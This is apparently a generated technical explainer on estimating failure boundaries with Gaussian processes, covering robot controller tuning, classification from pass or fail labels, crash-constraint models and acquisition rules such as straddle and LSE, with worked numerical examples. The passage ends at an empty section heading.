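# Estimating a failure boundary from few trials with Gaussian processes, and exploring before the estimate is finished

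## The task and the Gaussian process model

A legged robot keeps running at some controller settings and falls at others. Engineers can test settings by running the robot, but each fall takes up time and sometimes breaks parts, so they can do only a few runs. Estimating a failure boundary means using those runs to work out where safe operation ends across the whole range of settings, most of them untested. A common tool for this is the Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best guess and a margin of error at every untested setting.

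In *A Learnable Safety Measure*, Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019) study a simplified runner, modelled as an 80 kg point mass on a massless spring leg one metre long. Once per stride, at the top of the runner's flight, the controller sets only the angle at which the leg will land. Some angles lead to another stride, but others make the runner fall or reverse direction, and Heim and colleagues count both as failures.

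Their runner exists only in simulation, where falls do no damage. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn that one uncontrolled fall of a full-scale humanoid robot, which weighs 30 to 80 kg, can destroy sensors and damage actuators beyond repair. *Using Simulation to Improve Sample-Efficiency of Bayesian Optimization for Bipedal Robots* (2018) describes hardware experiments on ATRIAS, a 64 kg two-legged robot, typically with ten trials per run of the algorithm. Each trial lasted a minute at most, but parts often broke between trials, especially after unstable settings. Safe settings were also scarce. Of 100 random settings of a controller with five parameters, ten made the robot walk. With nine parameters, none of 100 did, though three did with an easier speed target.

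A setting x is a list of d numbers, and the safety function f(x) measures how far the system stays from failure at that setting. The safe set contains every x where f(x) is above a threshold t, and its edge, where f(x) = t, is the failure boundary. A trial runs the system once at a chosen x and returns a noisy measurement y of f(x). The task is to find the safe set in as few trials as possible. Researchers have used the temperature of an engine and the slope of the ground under a rover as safety functions. Some trials return only a pass or a fail, which requires a modified model. In some systems, failure becomes unavoidable several steps before it is visible.

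The methods come from several fields. *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries* (Bryan, Schneider and colleagues, 2005) treated threshold finding as a statistical problem in its own right, and used its solution to find which values of seven cosmological parameters fit measurements of the cosmic microwave background. Structural engineers wanted to estimate the probability that a structure fails under uncertain loads and material strengths, but each check is a slow computer simulation and standard sampling methods need thousands of them. *Active learning for structural reliability* (Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret, 2021) traces most of that field's current methods to two papers, by Bichon and colleagues in 2008 and Echard and colleagues in 2011. In the 2010s, roboticists added the requirement that the trials themselves avoid failure while the model is still learning. *Sequential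 design of computer experiments* (Bect, Ginsbourger and colleagues, 2010) dates the use of Gaussian processes for modelling unknown functions to around 1960, in time series analysis, optimization and geostatistics. Geostatisticians and reliability engineers call this kriging.

### The model

Before any trial, f(x) is unknown at every setting. A Gaussian process describes its value at each setting with a bell curve, which has a mean (usually zero) and a variance. It also links the bell curves at different settings, so a result at one setting changes the estimate at others. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the chapter *Regression* of their textbook on Gaussian processes, define the process by requiring that the function values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution.

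The kernel fixes by how much. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = σ_f² exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²)

Here σ_f² is the variance of f at any setting before the first trial, and ℓ is the length scale, roughly the distance needed before f can change much. With ℓ = 1, the correlation between two values of f is 0.88 at distance 0.5, 0.61 at distance 1, 0.14 at distance 2 and 0.01 at distance 3. Modellers often give each parameter its own length scale, since a robot may be sensitive to one gain and barely affected by another.

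This kernel assumes that f is smooth, but that is not always true of failure problems. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) describes Gaussian process methods as suited to functions that are at least continuous. Heim and colleagues encountered a milder version of this problem. Physically impossible states gave their runner's safety function a non-smooth edge, and their algorithm sampled more failures along that edge than along the smooth ones before it learned where the edge was.

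After n trials, put the results in a column y. Let K be the n × n matrix of kernel values between every pair of tried settings, k(x) the column of kernel values between x and each tried setting, σ_n² the variance of the noise, and I the identity matrix. Bayes' rule gives a new Gaussian process with mean and variance

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ k(x)

The mean is a weighted sum of the results. The variance is its value before any trial minus a reduction due to the trials. If the mean before the first trial is a nonzero constant, we subtract it from y at the start and add it back to μ(x) at the end.

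The mean and the standard deviation together give the safe probability, the model's current probability that x lies in the safe set:

p(x) = Φ((μ(x) − t) / σ(x))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so p(x) depends only on how many standard deviations the mean lies above the threshold. Sign conventions vary between papers. Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022) use Φ((t − μ)/σ) in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* because they want the probability of lying below a threshold, and Bect and colleagues treat high values of f as failures. The formula for p(x) gives the probability that f itself is above t. Finding the probability that the next noisy reading is above t requires adding σ_n² to the variance first.

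### Two trials, worked by hand

In a simple example, the system has one parameter, the kernel has ℓ = 1 and σ_f = 1, there is no noise, and the threshold is 0. The kernel is then exp(−d²/2), where d is now the distance between two settings. A trial at x = 0 returned +1, which is safe, and a trial at x = 2 returned −1, which is a failure. These settings are 2 apart, so the kernel value between them is e⁻² ≈ 0.1353.

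```
K      = [ 1        0.1353 ]      y     = [  1 ]
         [ 0.1353   1      ]              [ −1 ]

K⁻¹    = [  1.0187  −0.1379 ]     K⁻¹ y = [  1.1565 ]
         [ −0.1379   1.0187 ]             [ −1.1565 ]
```

Halfway between the trials, at x = 1, both kernel values are e^(−1/2) = 0.6065. The two results cancel in the mean, and some variance remains:

```
k(1)     = [ 0.6065  0.6065 ]
μ(1)     = 0.6065 × 1.1565 − 0.6065 × 1.1565 = 0
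K⁻¹ k(1) = [ 0.5342  0.5342 ]
σ²(1)    = 1 − 2 × 0.6065 × 0.5342 = 0.352,   so σ(1) = 0.59
p(1)     = Φ(0) = 0.50
```

At x = 0.5 the safe trial is much the closer of the two:

```
k(0.5)     = [ 0.8825  0.3247 ]
μ(0.5)     = 1.1565 × (0.8825 − 0.3247) = 0.65
K⁻¹ k(0.5) = [ 0.8542  0.2090 ]
σ²(0.5)    = 1 − 0.8825 × 0.8542 − 0.3247 × 0.2090 = 0.178,   so σ(0.5) = 0.42
p(0.5)     = Φ(0.645 / 0.422) = Φ(1.53) = 0.94
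```

The same arithmetic works at any other setting.

| x | Mean | Standard deviation | Safe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | −0.65 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.01 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

The mean is slightly higher at x = −1 than at x = 0.5, but the safe probability is lower because only one trial is nearby and the error bar is almost twice as wide. The safe probabilities at x = 1 and x = 5 are nearly equal for different reasons. Two informative trials pull the estimate in opposite directions at x = 1, while at x = 5 there is almost no information and the 0.49 reflects a starting mean equal to the threshold. With a starting mean of +1, the same trials would give a safe probability of 0.84 at x = 5.

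Noise in the readings makes the model's predictions less certain. If each reading had an error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the diagonal entries of the matrix to invert would rise from 1 to 1.25, and the probability that x = 0.5 is safe would drop from 0.94 to 0.81.

The results y appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance, so as long as the kernel settings stay fixed, the error bars depend on where the trials took place and not on how they turned out. If the trial at x = 2 had returned +1 instead, the mean at x = 1 would be 1.07 and the safe probability 0.96, but the standard deviation would still be 0.59. According to the textbook chapter *Gaussian Processes*, a single trial multiplies the standard deviation at another setting by √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the measurement and the value there. One noise-free trial at distance 1, where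 ρ = 0.61, reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.80, whether the robot fell or not. An engineer can therefore compute how much a trial will shrink the error bars before running it, and many of the rules for choosing trials use this.

The drawback of this property is that a surprising result does not widen the error bars unless someone re-estimates the kernel settings. If the model expects values of about ±1, a result of −10 at x = 2 would be far outside that range, but the error bar at x = 1 would not widen.

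Those settings matter a great deal. With ℓ = 0.5 the same two trials give a safe probability of 0.77 at x = 0.5, and with ℓ = 2 they give more than 0.9999. The usual way to choose is to maximize the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the model assigned to the observed results:

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ y − ½ log |K + σ_n² I| − (n/2) log 2π

The first term rewards a good fit, and the second penalizes kernels flexible enough to fit almost anything. Rasmussen and Williams demonstrate the method on data drawn from a process with ℓ = 1. With ℓ fixed at 0.3, the best-fitting model attributed the scatter to rapid wiggles with hardly any noise, and with ℓ fixed at 3, it attributed most of the variation to noise. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher at the true value than at either of these.

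Two trials are too few to choose the length scale ℓ by maximizing the marginal likelihood. In the worked example, the marginal likelihood keeps rising as ℓ shrinks towards zero, where a trial gives no information about any other setting. With so little data, the kernel has to come from another source. For the spring-legged runner, Heim and colleagues took it from simulations of a deliberately wrong model, with a spring 20% too soft. They reasoned that a kernel encodes only qualitative features of the function.

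### The sampling loop

An experimenter runs a few initial trials spread across the range of settings and fits the Gaussian process to the results. An acquisition function then scores the candidate settings, and the experimenter tries the one with the best score and refits the model with the new result. This cycle repeats until the estimate is good enough or the budget runs out.

Yeh (2026), in *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, runs this loop on simulated structures, with failure at or below a threshold of 0. The loop starts from at least 12 trials. In its standard form, it draws at least a million candidate settings and picks the one with the smallest |μ|/σ, whose probability of being safe is closest to one half. In the worked example, the pick between the two trials would be x = 1. For problems of up to 20 dimensions, Yeh re-estimates the kernel settings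 in every round. The loop stops after 100 + 10d trials, or earlier if the expected number of misclassified candidates stays at or below 2% of the number predicted to fail for two rounds in a row.

Bect and colleagues report a rule of thumb of ten initial trials per dimension, but call the right number a largely open question. A budget of that size suits simulation. For the five-parameter controller on ATRIAS, it would require 50 trials before the loop chose its first, whereas a typical run had only about ten trials in total.

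### Why a boundary is harder to pin down than an optimum

Bayesian optimization uses the same model and loop to find the best setting of a system, and many acquisition functions for boundaries are adapted from ones invented for it. An optimum is usually a single point, but a boundary in d parameters is generally a surface of d − 1 dimensions, which is a point for one parameter and a curve for two. The exceptions are functions that only touch the threshold or equal it over a whole region. With one parameter, the boundary is easy to find by bisection. If f is continuous and crosses the threshold once between a safe trial at 0 and a failed one at 2, ten rounds locate the crossing to within 0.002. Bryan and colleagues point out that bisection has no straightforward extension to more than one parameter, because a bracket around the surface contains infinitely many solutions.

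Dividing the range of each of d parameters into ten gives 10^d cells, which allows a rough comparison. The optimum is in one cell, while a flat boundary straight across the range passes through 10 cells when d = 2, 100 when d = 3 and 10,000 when d = 5. The kernel reduces the number of trials needed, since one trial is informative about all the cells within about a length scale, but that number still grows with dimension. *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions* (Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the work between a global search and local refinement near the threshold.

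The boundary may also come in several pieces. Bryan and colleagues note that a method that finds the best setting and then explores around it will miss any safe region not connected to the first, and failure regions can be missed in the same way. Yeh measured how often this happens on three simulated systems that fail as soon as any one of several components fails. When a popular gradient-based optimizer chose the trials, 59 of 60 runs ended with at least one failure region not properly learned. Across all the methods Yeh compared, 198 runs ended this way, and every one of them underestimated the probability of failure.

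Mapping f accurately everywhere would also locate the boundary, but it wastes trials on settings that are clearly safe or clearly hopeless. On a two-parameter test function, Bryan and colleagues needed about half as many trials when they aimed at the boundary as when they tried to reduce uncertainty everywhere. On a physical system, however, aiming at the boundary leads to repeated failures. An optimizer can stop testing a bad region after enough trials, while a boundary search keeps returning to the edge. If the search always picks settings with a safe probability near one half, and the probabilities are right, about half of its trials end in a fall.

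## Learning from pass or fail labels

Many trials record only a pass or a fail, such as whether a robot stays up or falls, and don't measure how close the system came to failing. Gaussian process regression isn't naturally suited to these labels because it assumes each observation equals f(x) plus a Gaussian error. Gaussian process classification still models f with a Gaussian process but changes how f relates to the data.

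### From a latent function to a pass probability

In classification, f is a latent function, a smooth function that nobody observes directly. Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification*, turn it into a probability with the probit link:

P(pass at x) = Φ(f(x))

A latent value of 0 means a pass probability of 0.5, a value of 1 means 0.84 and 2 means 0.98. *Multiple Gaussian Process Models* (2011) gives an equivalent description, in which a trial passes when f(x) plus Gaussian noise is above zero. A new noise value is drawn for each trial, with variance 1 for the probit link.

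Write y = +1 for a pass and y = −1 for a fail. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution of the latent values at the tried settings once the labels are in:

p(f | labels) ∝ N(f | 0, K) × Φ(y₁f₁) × … × Φ(yₙfₙ)

Each factor Φ(yᵢfᵢ) scales down the probability density at latent values fᵢ that disagree with the label yᵢ. The resulting posterior is skewed and has no closed form. The usual approach is to approximate it with a Gaussian, whose mean m and covariance A can be chosen in several ways.

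Laplace's approximation places a Gaussian at the peak of the posterior and matches the curvature there. *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes* (Williams and Barber, 1998) applied it to this model. Expectation propagation instead replaces the Φ for each label with a Gaussian factor. It removes one factor, puts the exact Φ back, computes the resulting mean and variance, and adjusts the factor to reproduce them. It repeats this for each label in turn until the factors settle. About 20 rounds are generally enough, according to *Gaussian process emulation for discontinuous response surfaces* (Ghosh, Gavaghan and Mirams, 2018). Variational inference looks for the Gaussian that diverges least from the posterior, which is equivalent to maximizing a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* (Nickisch and Rasmussen, 2008) compares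 these methods and recommends expectation propagation in almost all cases, unless computing time is very short.

With m and A in hand, the prediction at any setting x takes three lines:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ m

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K⁻¹ − K⁻¹ A K⁻¹) k(x)

predicted pass probability = Φ(μ(x) / √(1 + σ²(x)))

The 1 under the root is the variance of the noise in the trial itself.

With a single label, the approximations can be compared with the exact answer. If f has mean 0 and variance 1 at some setting, all pass probabilities between 0 and 1 are equally likely before the trial, and the prediction is 0.5. After one pass, the exact probability that the next trial at that setting also passes is 2/3. Expectation propagation gives 0.668 and Laplace's approximation gives 0.653. Laplace's figure is lower because the posterior is skewed, with its peak closer to zero than its mean.

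Unlike in regression, the error bars also depend on the results, which makes it harder to compute in advance how a trial would change the estimate.

### An uncertain boundary and a random trial

When the same setting sometimes passes and sometimes fails, the engineer has to define "safe" by choosing a required pass rate, say 90%. The safe set is then every setting that meets this rate. On the latent scale, the rate becomes a threshold t, which is 0 for 50% and 1.28 for 90%. The probability that a setting is safe is Φ((μ − t)/σ), as in regression.

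The safe probability differs from the predicted pass probability. For example, if the required rate is 50%, a setting with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1 is almost certainly safe, but its predicted pass probability is only 0.69, so about three trials in ten will fail. If the required rate is 90%, the safe probability of the same setting is almost zero.

The pass probability has its own error bar, for which Letham and colleagues derive a formula:

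variance of the pass probability = Φ(a) − Φ(a)² − 2T(a, c)

Here a = μ/√(1 + σ²), c = 1/√(1 + 2σ²), and T is Owen's T function, which standard software can evaluate. The first two terms together are the variance of the next label, and 2T(a, c) is the part of that variance that would remain even if the engineer knew f exactly.

Two settings with the same predicted pass probability can differ greatly on this measure. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, as before any trial, the predicted pass probability is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.29. At a heavily tested setting with μ = 0 and σ = 0.1, the prediction is also 0.5, but the standard deviation is only 0.04. The first setting is worth testing, while further trials at the second will hardly change the estimate, because its pass probability is already known to be close to 0.5.

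### The information in one label

*Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes* (Wu, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes a perception experiment in which people see two images and pick the distorted one. Someone who sees no difference is right half the time, and someone who sees it clearly is always right. Researchers often put the detection threshold at 75%. At that threshold, a single pass or fail label has a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 0.43, which is nearly as large as the 0.5 range between guessing and certainty, so one answer hardly helps to place the setting within that range.

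Averaging repeated trials reduces the error slowly. Ten trials at that setting leave a standard error of 0.14, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 75. The kernel combines information from labels at neighbouring settings, so a classifier can work with fewer trials per setting, but perception studies still use hundreds or thousands of trials in total.

In a deterministic system, a setting either always passes or always fails, so one trial shows whether it is safe and a repeat adds nothing. One bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In the example with mean 0 and variance 1, a first random label gives 0.28 bits about f at that setting, and a second label after a pass gives 0.20. A first deterministic label gives a full bit about whether the setting is safe, and a second gives none.

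The variance σ_f² of the latent function controls where a model lies between these cases. As σ_f shrinks, every pass probability approaches one half whatever the labels are, an extreme that Nickisch and Rasmussen call "ignorant". As σ_f grows, the link approaches a step at the boundary, which they call "hard cut". A few labels cannot determine σ_f. For example, with one pass at x = 0, one failure at x = 2 and a length scale of 1, the marginal likelihood is 0.25 at the ignorant extreme and 0.23 at the hard-cut extreme. Repeating a few trials is therefore worthwhile, because two different results at the same setting prove that the system is random.

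*Active Expansion Sampling for Learning Feasible Domains in an Unbounded Input Space* (Chen and Fuge, 2017) presents a method for finding the region of acceptable designs, such as car bodies that meet requirements on looks and function. Testing a design again always gives the same label, but the classifier uses a logistic link, similar in shape to the probit, with the latent variance fixed at 1. Before any data are collected, this puts 95% of the pass probabilities between 0.12 and 0.88. That does little harm to the boundary estimate, which needs only the sign of the latent mean, but it would matter to someone who read the outputs as failure rates.

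### Graded values, labels and crashes

Some systems return a measured margin when a trial succeeds but only a failure label when it crashes, because the crash ends the trial early and leaves no usable measurement. The table compares these kinds of data using the earlier two-trial example, with a pass at x = 0 and a failure at x = 2. It gives the exact safe probability under four assumptions about what the trials returned.

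| x | Values of +1 and −1 | Value of +1, then a crash with no value | Deterministic labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |

Losing the value of the crash barely changes the estimate near the successful trial. At x = 0.5 the safe probability is 0.94 with or without it, compared with 0.76 from deterministic labels and 0.65 from random ones. The loss matters more near the failure, and at x = 1.5 the crash data do no better than deterministic labels, because they show only that f(2) is below zero.

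A common workaround is to invent a value for the crash and continue with regression, but the estimated boundary then depends on that value. If the engineer scores the crash as −10 instead of −1 and keeps the same kernel, the boundary moves from x = 1 to x = 0.27, and the estimated probability that x = 0.5 is safe drops from 0.94 to 0.002.

A fixed penalty for failure can also be set too low. *Classified Regression for Bayesian Optimization* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier work in which the humanoid robot Apollo was learning to balance a pole, and every failed attempt received a penalty chosen in advance. During the search, a controller that kept the pole up, but badly, scored worse than one that dropped it. The researchers had to choose a larger penalty, discard the data and start again.

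### A model that learns where the crash happens

Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, remove the need for a penalty. They model a quantity g(x), such as electric current, that must stay below a limit c which nobody knows beforehand. A success contributes its reading in the usual way, plus the fact that g(x) was below c. A crash contributes only the fact that g(x) was above c:

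```
success with reading y:   N(y | g(x), σ_n²)  if g(x) ≤ c,  otherwise 0
crash:                    1                  if g(x) ≥ c,  otherwise 0
```

These cut-offs make the posterior non-Gaussian, so Marco and colleagues approximate it with expectation propagation. The pass probability is then Φ((c − μ(x))/σ(x)). The denominator is σ(x) rather than √(1 + σ(x)²) because g alone determines whether the robot crashes, with no extra noise in the label.

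The model estimates c together with the kernel settings, by maximizing the approximate marginal likelihood times a prior for each. The prior for c allows only values above the largest reading from a successful trial. Some prior is essential at the start, because Marco and colleagues found in their 2019 paper that without one, the estimate of c goes to plus infinity when every trial has succeeded and to minus infinity when every trial has crashed.

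A second, ordinary Gaussian process models the objective, which is the quantity the engineer wants to improve. It uses only the successful trials. The next trial is run at the point where the expected improvement times the pass probability is highest.

In the robot experiment, Solo, a light four-legged robot, had to jump as high as possible. High jumps draw a lot of current, and too much current makes the voltage drop, which causes the control boards to shut down all the motors and the robot to crash. Marco and colleagues tuned four controller gains over 50 trials and took g to be the sum of the peak currents in the eight motors. Ten of the crashes were in one corner of the range, where the gains were high. The best jump, in trial 26, used gains close to that corner. Ten repeats of it averaged 0.784 m, compared with 0.65 m from earlier manual tuning. Marco and colleagues report a 34% improvement,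 which is correct if height is measured from the robot's resting position at 0.25 m, but the improvement is 21% if height is measured from the ground.

The model estimated the current limit at 112.34 A, about 8 A more than the best jump needed. Marco and colleagues report no independent measurement of the limit, so their simulated problems, where the true limit was 0 on a scale from −1 to +1, are better evidence of how accurate such estimates are. Those estimates were off by about 5% of the full range and were slightly too high on average. The prior causes this bias because it places the limit, c, a little above the largest successful reading. Someone mapping a failure boundary should correct for the bias, because an overestimated limit makes some failing settings look safe.

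The same simulations compared the crash model with fixed penalties over 100 runs of 100 trials each. In ten dimensions, 78% of the crash model's trials were safe, compared with 53% when every failure received a high fixed penalty. The difference was smaller in six dimensions (69% against 65%) and in two (79% against 70%). Another method, which used only labels, had more safe trials than either on all three problems (81% to 96%). But it stayed close to its starting point and missed better regions, so its higher safety rate probably came more from cautious searching than from its classifier.

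The crash model is useful only if successful trials return a reading related to the cause of failure. Marco and colleagues see no special benefit in it when the constraint yields only labels. They also distinguish it from a 2015 method by Schreiter and colleagues, which combines labels with readings available only near the boundary.

### Adding other kinds of response

The crash model handles one particular mixture of data. Wu and colleagues provide a general recipe, the mixed-likelihood Gaussian process. All the data inform one latent function, but each type of data t has its own formula p_t for the probability of a response given f. Variational inference then maximizes

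Σₜ E_q[log pₜ(yₜ | f)] − KL(q, p)

where q is the approximating Gaussian, p is the Gaussian process before any data, and KL measures how far q has moved from p. Adding a new type of response means adding one more term to the sum.

Graded readings can include values that an expert already knows. In the perception task, the pass probability must be 0.5 when the two images are identical, so f must be 0 there. Wu and colleagues enter this as a graded reading of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, which confines the pass probability at that point to between 0.42 and 0.58 with 95% probability. Matching that precision would require about 160 real labels at the same setting. A smaller standard deviation did not necessarily help, because the model then adapted too slowly to new labels.

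They compared using the known values with adding made-up labels at the same points, with five passes and five failures wherever the pass probability was one half. On three simulated functions, the known values gave more accurate estimates of the set below the 75% threshold. They also did so on a test built from 900 real responses about camera positions in a virtual-reality headset, although with one of the two rules for choosing trials the advantage was mainly in the early rounds.

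The other use is learning from people's ratings of how sure they are. Five participants each felt 50 pairs of surfaces, said which was rougher, and rated their confidence from one to nine. Wu and colleagues trained the model on 20 of each person's pairs and tested it on the other 30. The ratings improved both the predicted probabilities and the predicted choices for four of the five. The fifth had given the top rating 48% of the time, so those ratings contained little information. One of the paper's authors also made 472 comparisons between pairs of robot gaits, and confidence ratings helped to predict which gait that author preferred.

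None of these experiments involved a machine that crashed. The method should still work when an engineer knows some outcomes for certain, or can grade how close a robot that stayed up came to falling, provided the grades depend on the same latent function as the falls.

### When to stop using regression

Regression remains the better choice when the measured margin varies smoothly through the boundary, as an engine's temperature does when it passes its limit. Every reading then helps estimate the distance to the boundary, and failed trials are as informative as successful ones. Regression is unsuitable when the margin jumps, because a smooth kernel has to bridge the jump. Values from the far side then distort the estimate on the near side, much as the invented score of −10 did.

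Ghosh and colleagues encountered such jumps in a simulation of heart cells exposed to drugs, where they wanted to predict how long each electrical pulse lasts. Under some drug effects the cell never fires, and under others it never returns to rest. The duration has no meaning in these cases, and there is no smooth transition between them and a normal pulse. They therefore first trained a classifier to find the region where normal pulses occur, then fit a regression only inside that region. The same approach can be applied to a failure boundary by using the pass or fail labels to locate the boundary and the graded values to model how well the system performs within it.

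The classifier needs more trials than many physical systems allow. On a problem with only two inputs, Ghosh and colleagues started with 10 random simulations and added 10 per round. The classifier had a usable estimate of the boundaries after four rounds, a total of 50 simulations. On a robot limited to ten trials, a sensor that measures how well each successful run went may help more than a better classifier.

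## Choosing the next trial by scoring single points

The simplest acquisition functions score each setting from its own mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), ignoring what a trial there would reveal about other settings. They take very little computing time.

### Four scores

Bryan and colleagues compared several such scores. With p for the safe probability at x and t for the threshold, four of them are:

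```
variance                       σ²(x)
misclassification probability  min(p, 1 − p)
entropy                        −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)
straddle                       1.96 σ(x) − |μ(x) − t|
```

The misclassification probability is the chance of being wrong when the model calls x safe for p above one half and failing otherwise. Entropy expresses the same doubt in bits, from 0 when p is 0 or 1 up to 1 when p is one half. The straddle is high where the mean is close to the threshold and the error bar is wide. In the two-trial example, with a result of +1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 2, the scores are:

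| x | Mean | Standard deviation | Misclassification probability | Entropy | Straddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.16 |
| 2.5 | −0.97 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.13 | −0.06 |
| 3 | −0.69 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 4 | −0.16 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 1.79 |

If the settings range from 0 to 3, the variance is largest at x = 3, while the other three scores are highest at x = 1, the model's estimate of the boundary.

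The variance score does not depend on the threshold. *Correcting Boundary Bias and Observation Independence in Bayesian Experimental Design* (Jarl, Scragg and Bånkestad, 2026) points out that, with fixed kernel settings, the score does not depend on the results either, so an engineer could write down the whole sequence of trials before running any of them.

Misclassification probability and entropy rise and fall together, so they always pick the same setting. Their weakness is that they can keep choosing settings near a boundary that is already well located. Suppose the trial at x = 1 returns +0.2. The estimated boundary moves to x = 1.14, where the safe probability is again exactly one half, so both scores choose that setting next. But the standard deviation there is only 0.05, and the boundary is already known to within about 0.07. The straddle score is 0.10 at x = 1.14 and 0.61 at x =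 3, so using it would place the next trial on the untested side.

Bryan and colleagues saw the same behaviour on a larger scale. On one two-parameter function, choosing trials at random reached 99% accuracy after an average of 617 trials, but choosing them by entropy had not reached that accuracy after 10,000.

A third score, the misclassification probability Φ(−|μ − t|/σ), gives the same ranking. It is largest where |μ − t|/σ is smallest, which is the point Yeh's loop for structural reliability picks. Sahli Costabal, Perdikaris and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-fidelity classification using Gaussian processes*, apply this rule to binary labels to find the conditions under which simulated heart tissue develops an arrhythmia. They warn that picking the smallest |μ| alone is very likely to miss any boundary that the initial trials did not detect, and they divide by σ to encourage exploration.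 Dividing by σ helps away from the estimated boundary, but on the boundary the numerator is zero, so σ makes no difference and the search can still get stuck.

The straddle avoids this by adding the uncertainty instead of dividing by it. It is positive exactly when the threshold lies inside the 95% interval μ ± 1.96σ. At x = 2.5 it is slightly negative, because the model is 98% sure that this setting fails. Multiplying the uncertainty by a measure of doubt also works, as the average trial counts from Bryan and colleagues show:

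| Score | Two parameters, smooth (99% accuracy) | Two parameters, with jumps (99%) | Four parameters, smooth (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 617 | 7,727 | 6,254 |
| Entropy | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 6,121 |
| Variance | 207 | 4,306 | 2,320 |
| Entropy × variance | 117 | 1,621 | 1,210 |
| Misclassification probability × standard deviation | 113 | 740 | 1,362 |
| Straddle | 106 | 963 | 1,265 |

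The three combined scores perform similarly on the smooth functions, and the straddle is not the best on the other two problems. Including both closeness to the threshold and uncertainty in a score matters more than how the score combines them. The search for the highest score can also be rough. Bryan and colleagues scored 1,000 random candidates per round, and cutting this to 31 on the smooth two-parameter function raised the straddle's count only from 106 to 123.

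*Physics-informed Bayesian optimization of high-order harmonic generation in gases* (2026) still uses the straddle with its original constant. It applies the straddle to simulations of laser light being converted to higher frequencies, to find where the efficiency crosses a chosen level.

### The LSE algorithm

The straddle comes with no rule for when to stop. Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, supply one in an algorithm they call LSE. It works on a finite list of settings and keeps an interval for f(x) at each one. The user chooses a tolerance ε, and each round has four steps:

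1. Compute μ(x) ± √β σ(x) for every unclassified setting, where √β is a confidence multiplier. Keep only the part that overlaps the setting's previous interval, so that intervals can shrink but never grow.
2. Classify a setting as safe if the lower end of its interval is above t − ε, and as failing if the upper end is at or below t + ε. Classifications are permanent.
3. Stop if every setting has been classified.
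4. Otherwise, run the next trial at the unclassified setting with the greatest ambiguity, which is the smaller of the distances from the threshold to the two ends of the interval.

Without the overlap in step 1, and with a multiplier of 1.96, the ambiguity equals the straddle score, which is the smaller of μ + 1.96σ − t and t − μ + 1.96σ.

LSE can be applied to the two-trial example using seven settings from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.5, with a multiplier of 1.96 and ε = 0.2. After the two trials, it has classified 0 and 0.5 as safe and 1.5, 2 and 2.5 as failing, which leaves 1 and 3 unclassified. The ambiguity at x = 1 is 0.95, lower than the straddle's 1.16, because the lower end of the interval was −0.95 after the first trial and LSE keeps that tighter limit. At x = 3 the ambiguity is only 0.86, so the next trial is at x = 1.

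LSE's classifications are permanent, which saves trials but prevents it from correcting mistakes. If the length scale is too long, the intervals are too narrow, and LSE may classify a failing setting as safe and never test it.

Gotovos and colleagues prove a limit on the number of trials, assuming that f really is a draw from the Gaussian process in the model. LSE stops after at most N trials, where N is the smallest number that satisfies

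N / (β_N γ_N) ≥ C / ε²

γ_N is the most information that any N trials could provide about f, and C depends on the noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ, the only misclassified settings are those where f is within ε of the threshold. For the squared-exponential kernel used in the example, the condition becomes N/(log N)^(d+2) ≥ C/ε², with a different constant C. Halving the tolerance therefore raises the limit more than fourfold.

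This limit shows how the number of trials needed grows, but it is too loose for deciding how many to plan. At N = 100, (log N)^(d+2) is about 450 with two parameters and 44,000 with five. In their experiments, Gotovos and colleagues set the multiplier to 3, below the values the proof requires.

One experiment mapped where the chlorophyll concentration in Lake Zurich exceeded a limit, using readings that an autonomous boat had collected. Another located the servers around the world that took more than 200 milliseconds to respond. LSE and the straddle performed about equally well in both experiments, and clearly better than the variance score.

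Gotovos and colleagues also chose trials in batches of 30. Taking the 30 highest straddle scores worked poorly because the picks clustered together. Choosing one setting at a time and updating σ, but not μ, after each choice worked much better. This is possible because σ doesn't depend on the results. The method was only slightly less accurate than choosing each trial after seeing the previous result. For the lake, visiting the settings one at a time required more than six times as much travel as planning a route through each batch.

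### Why trials pile up at the edges

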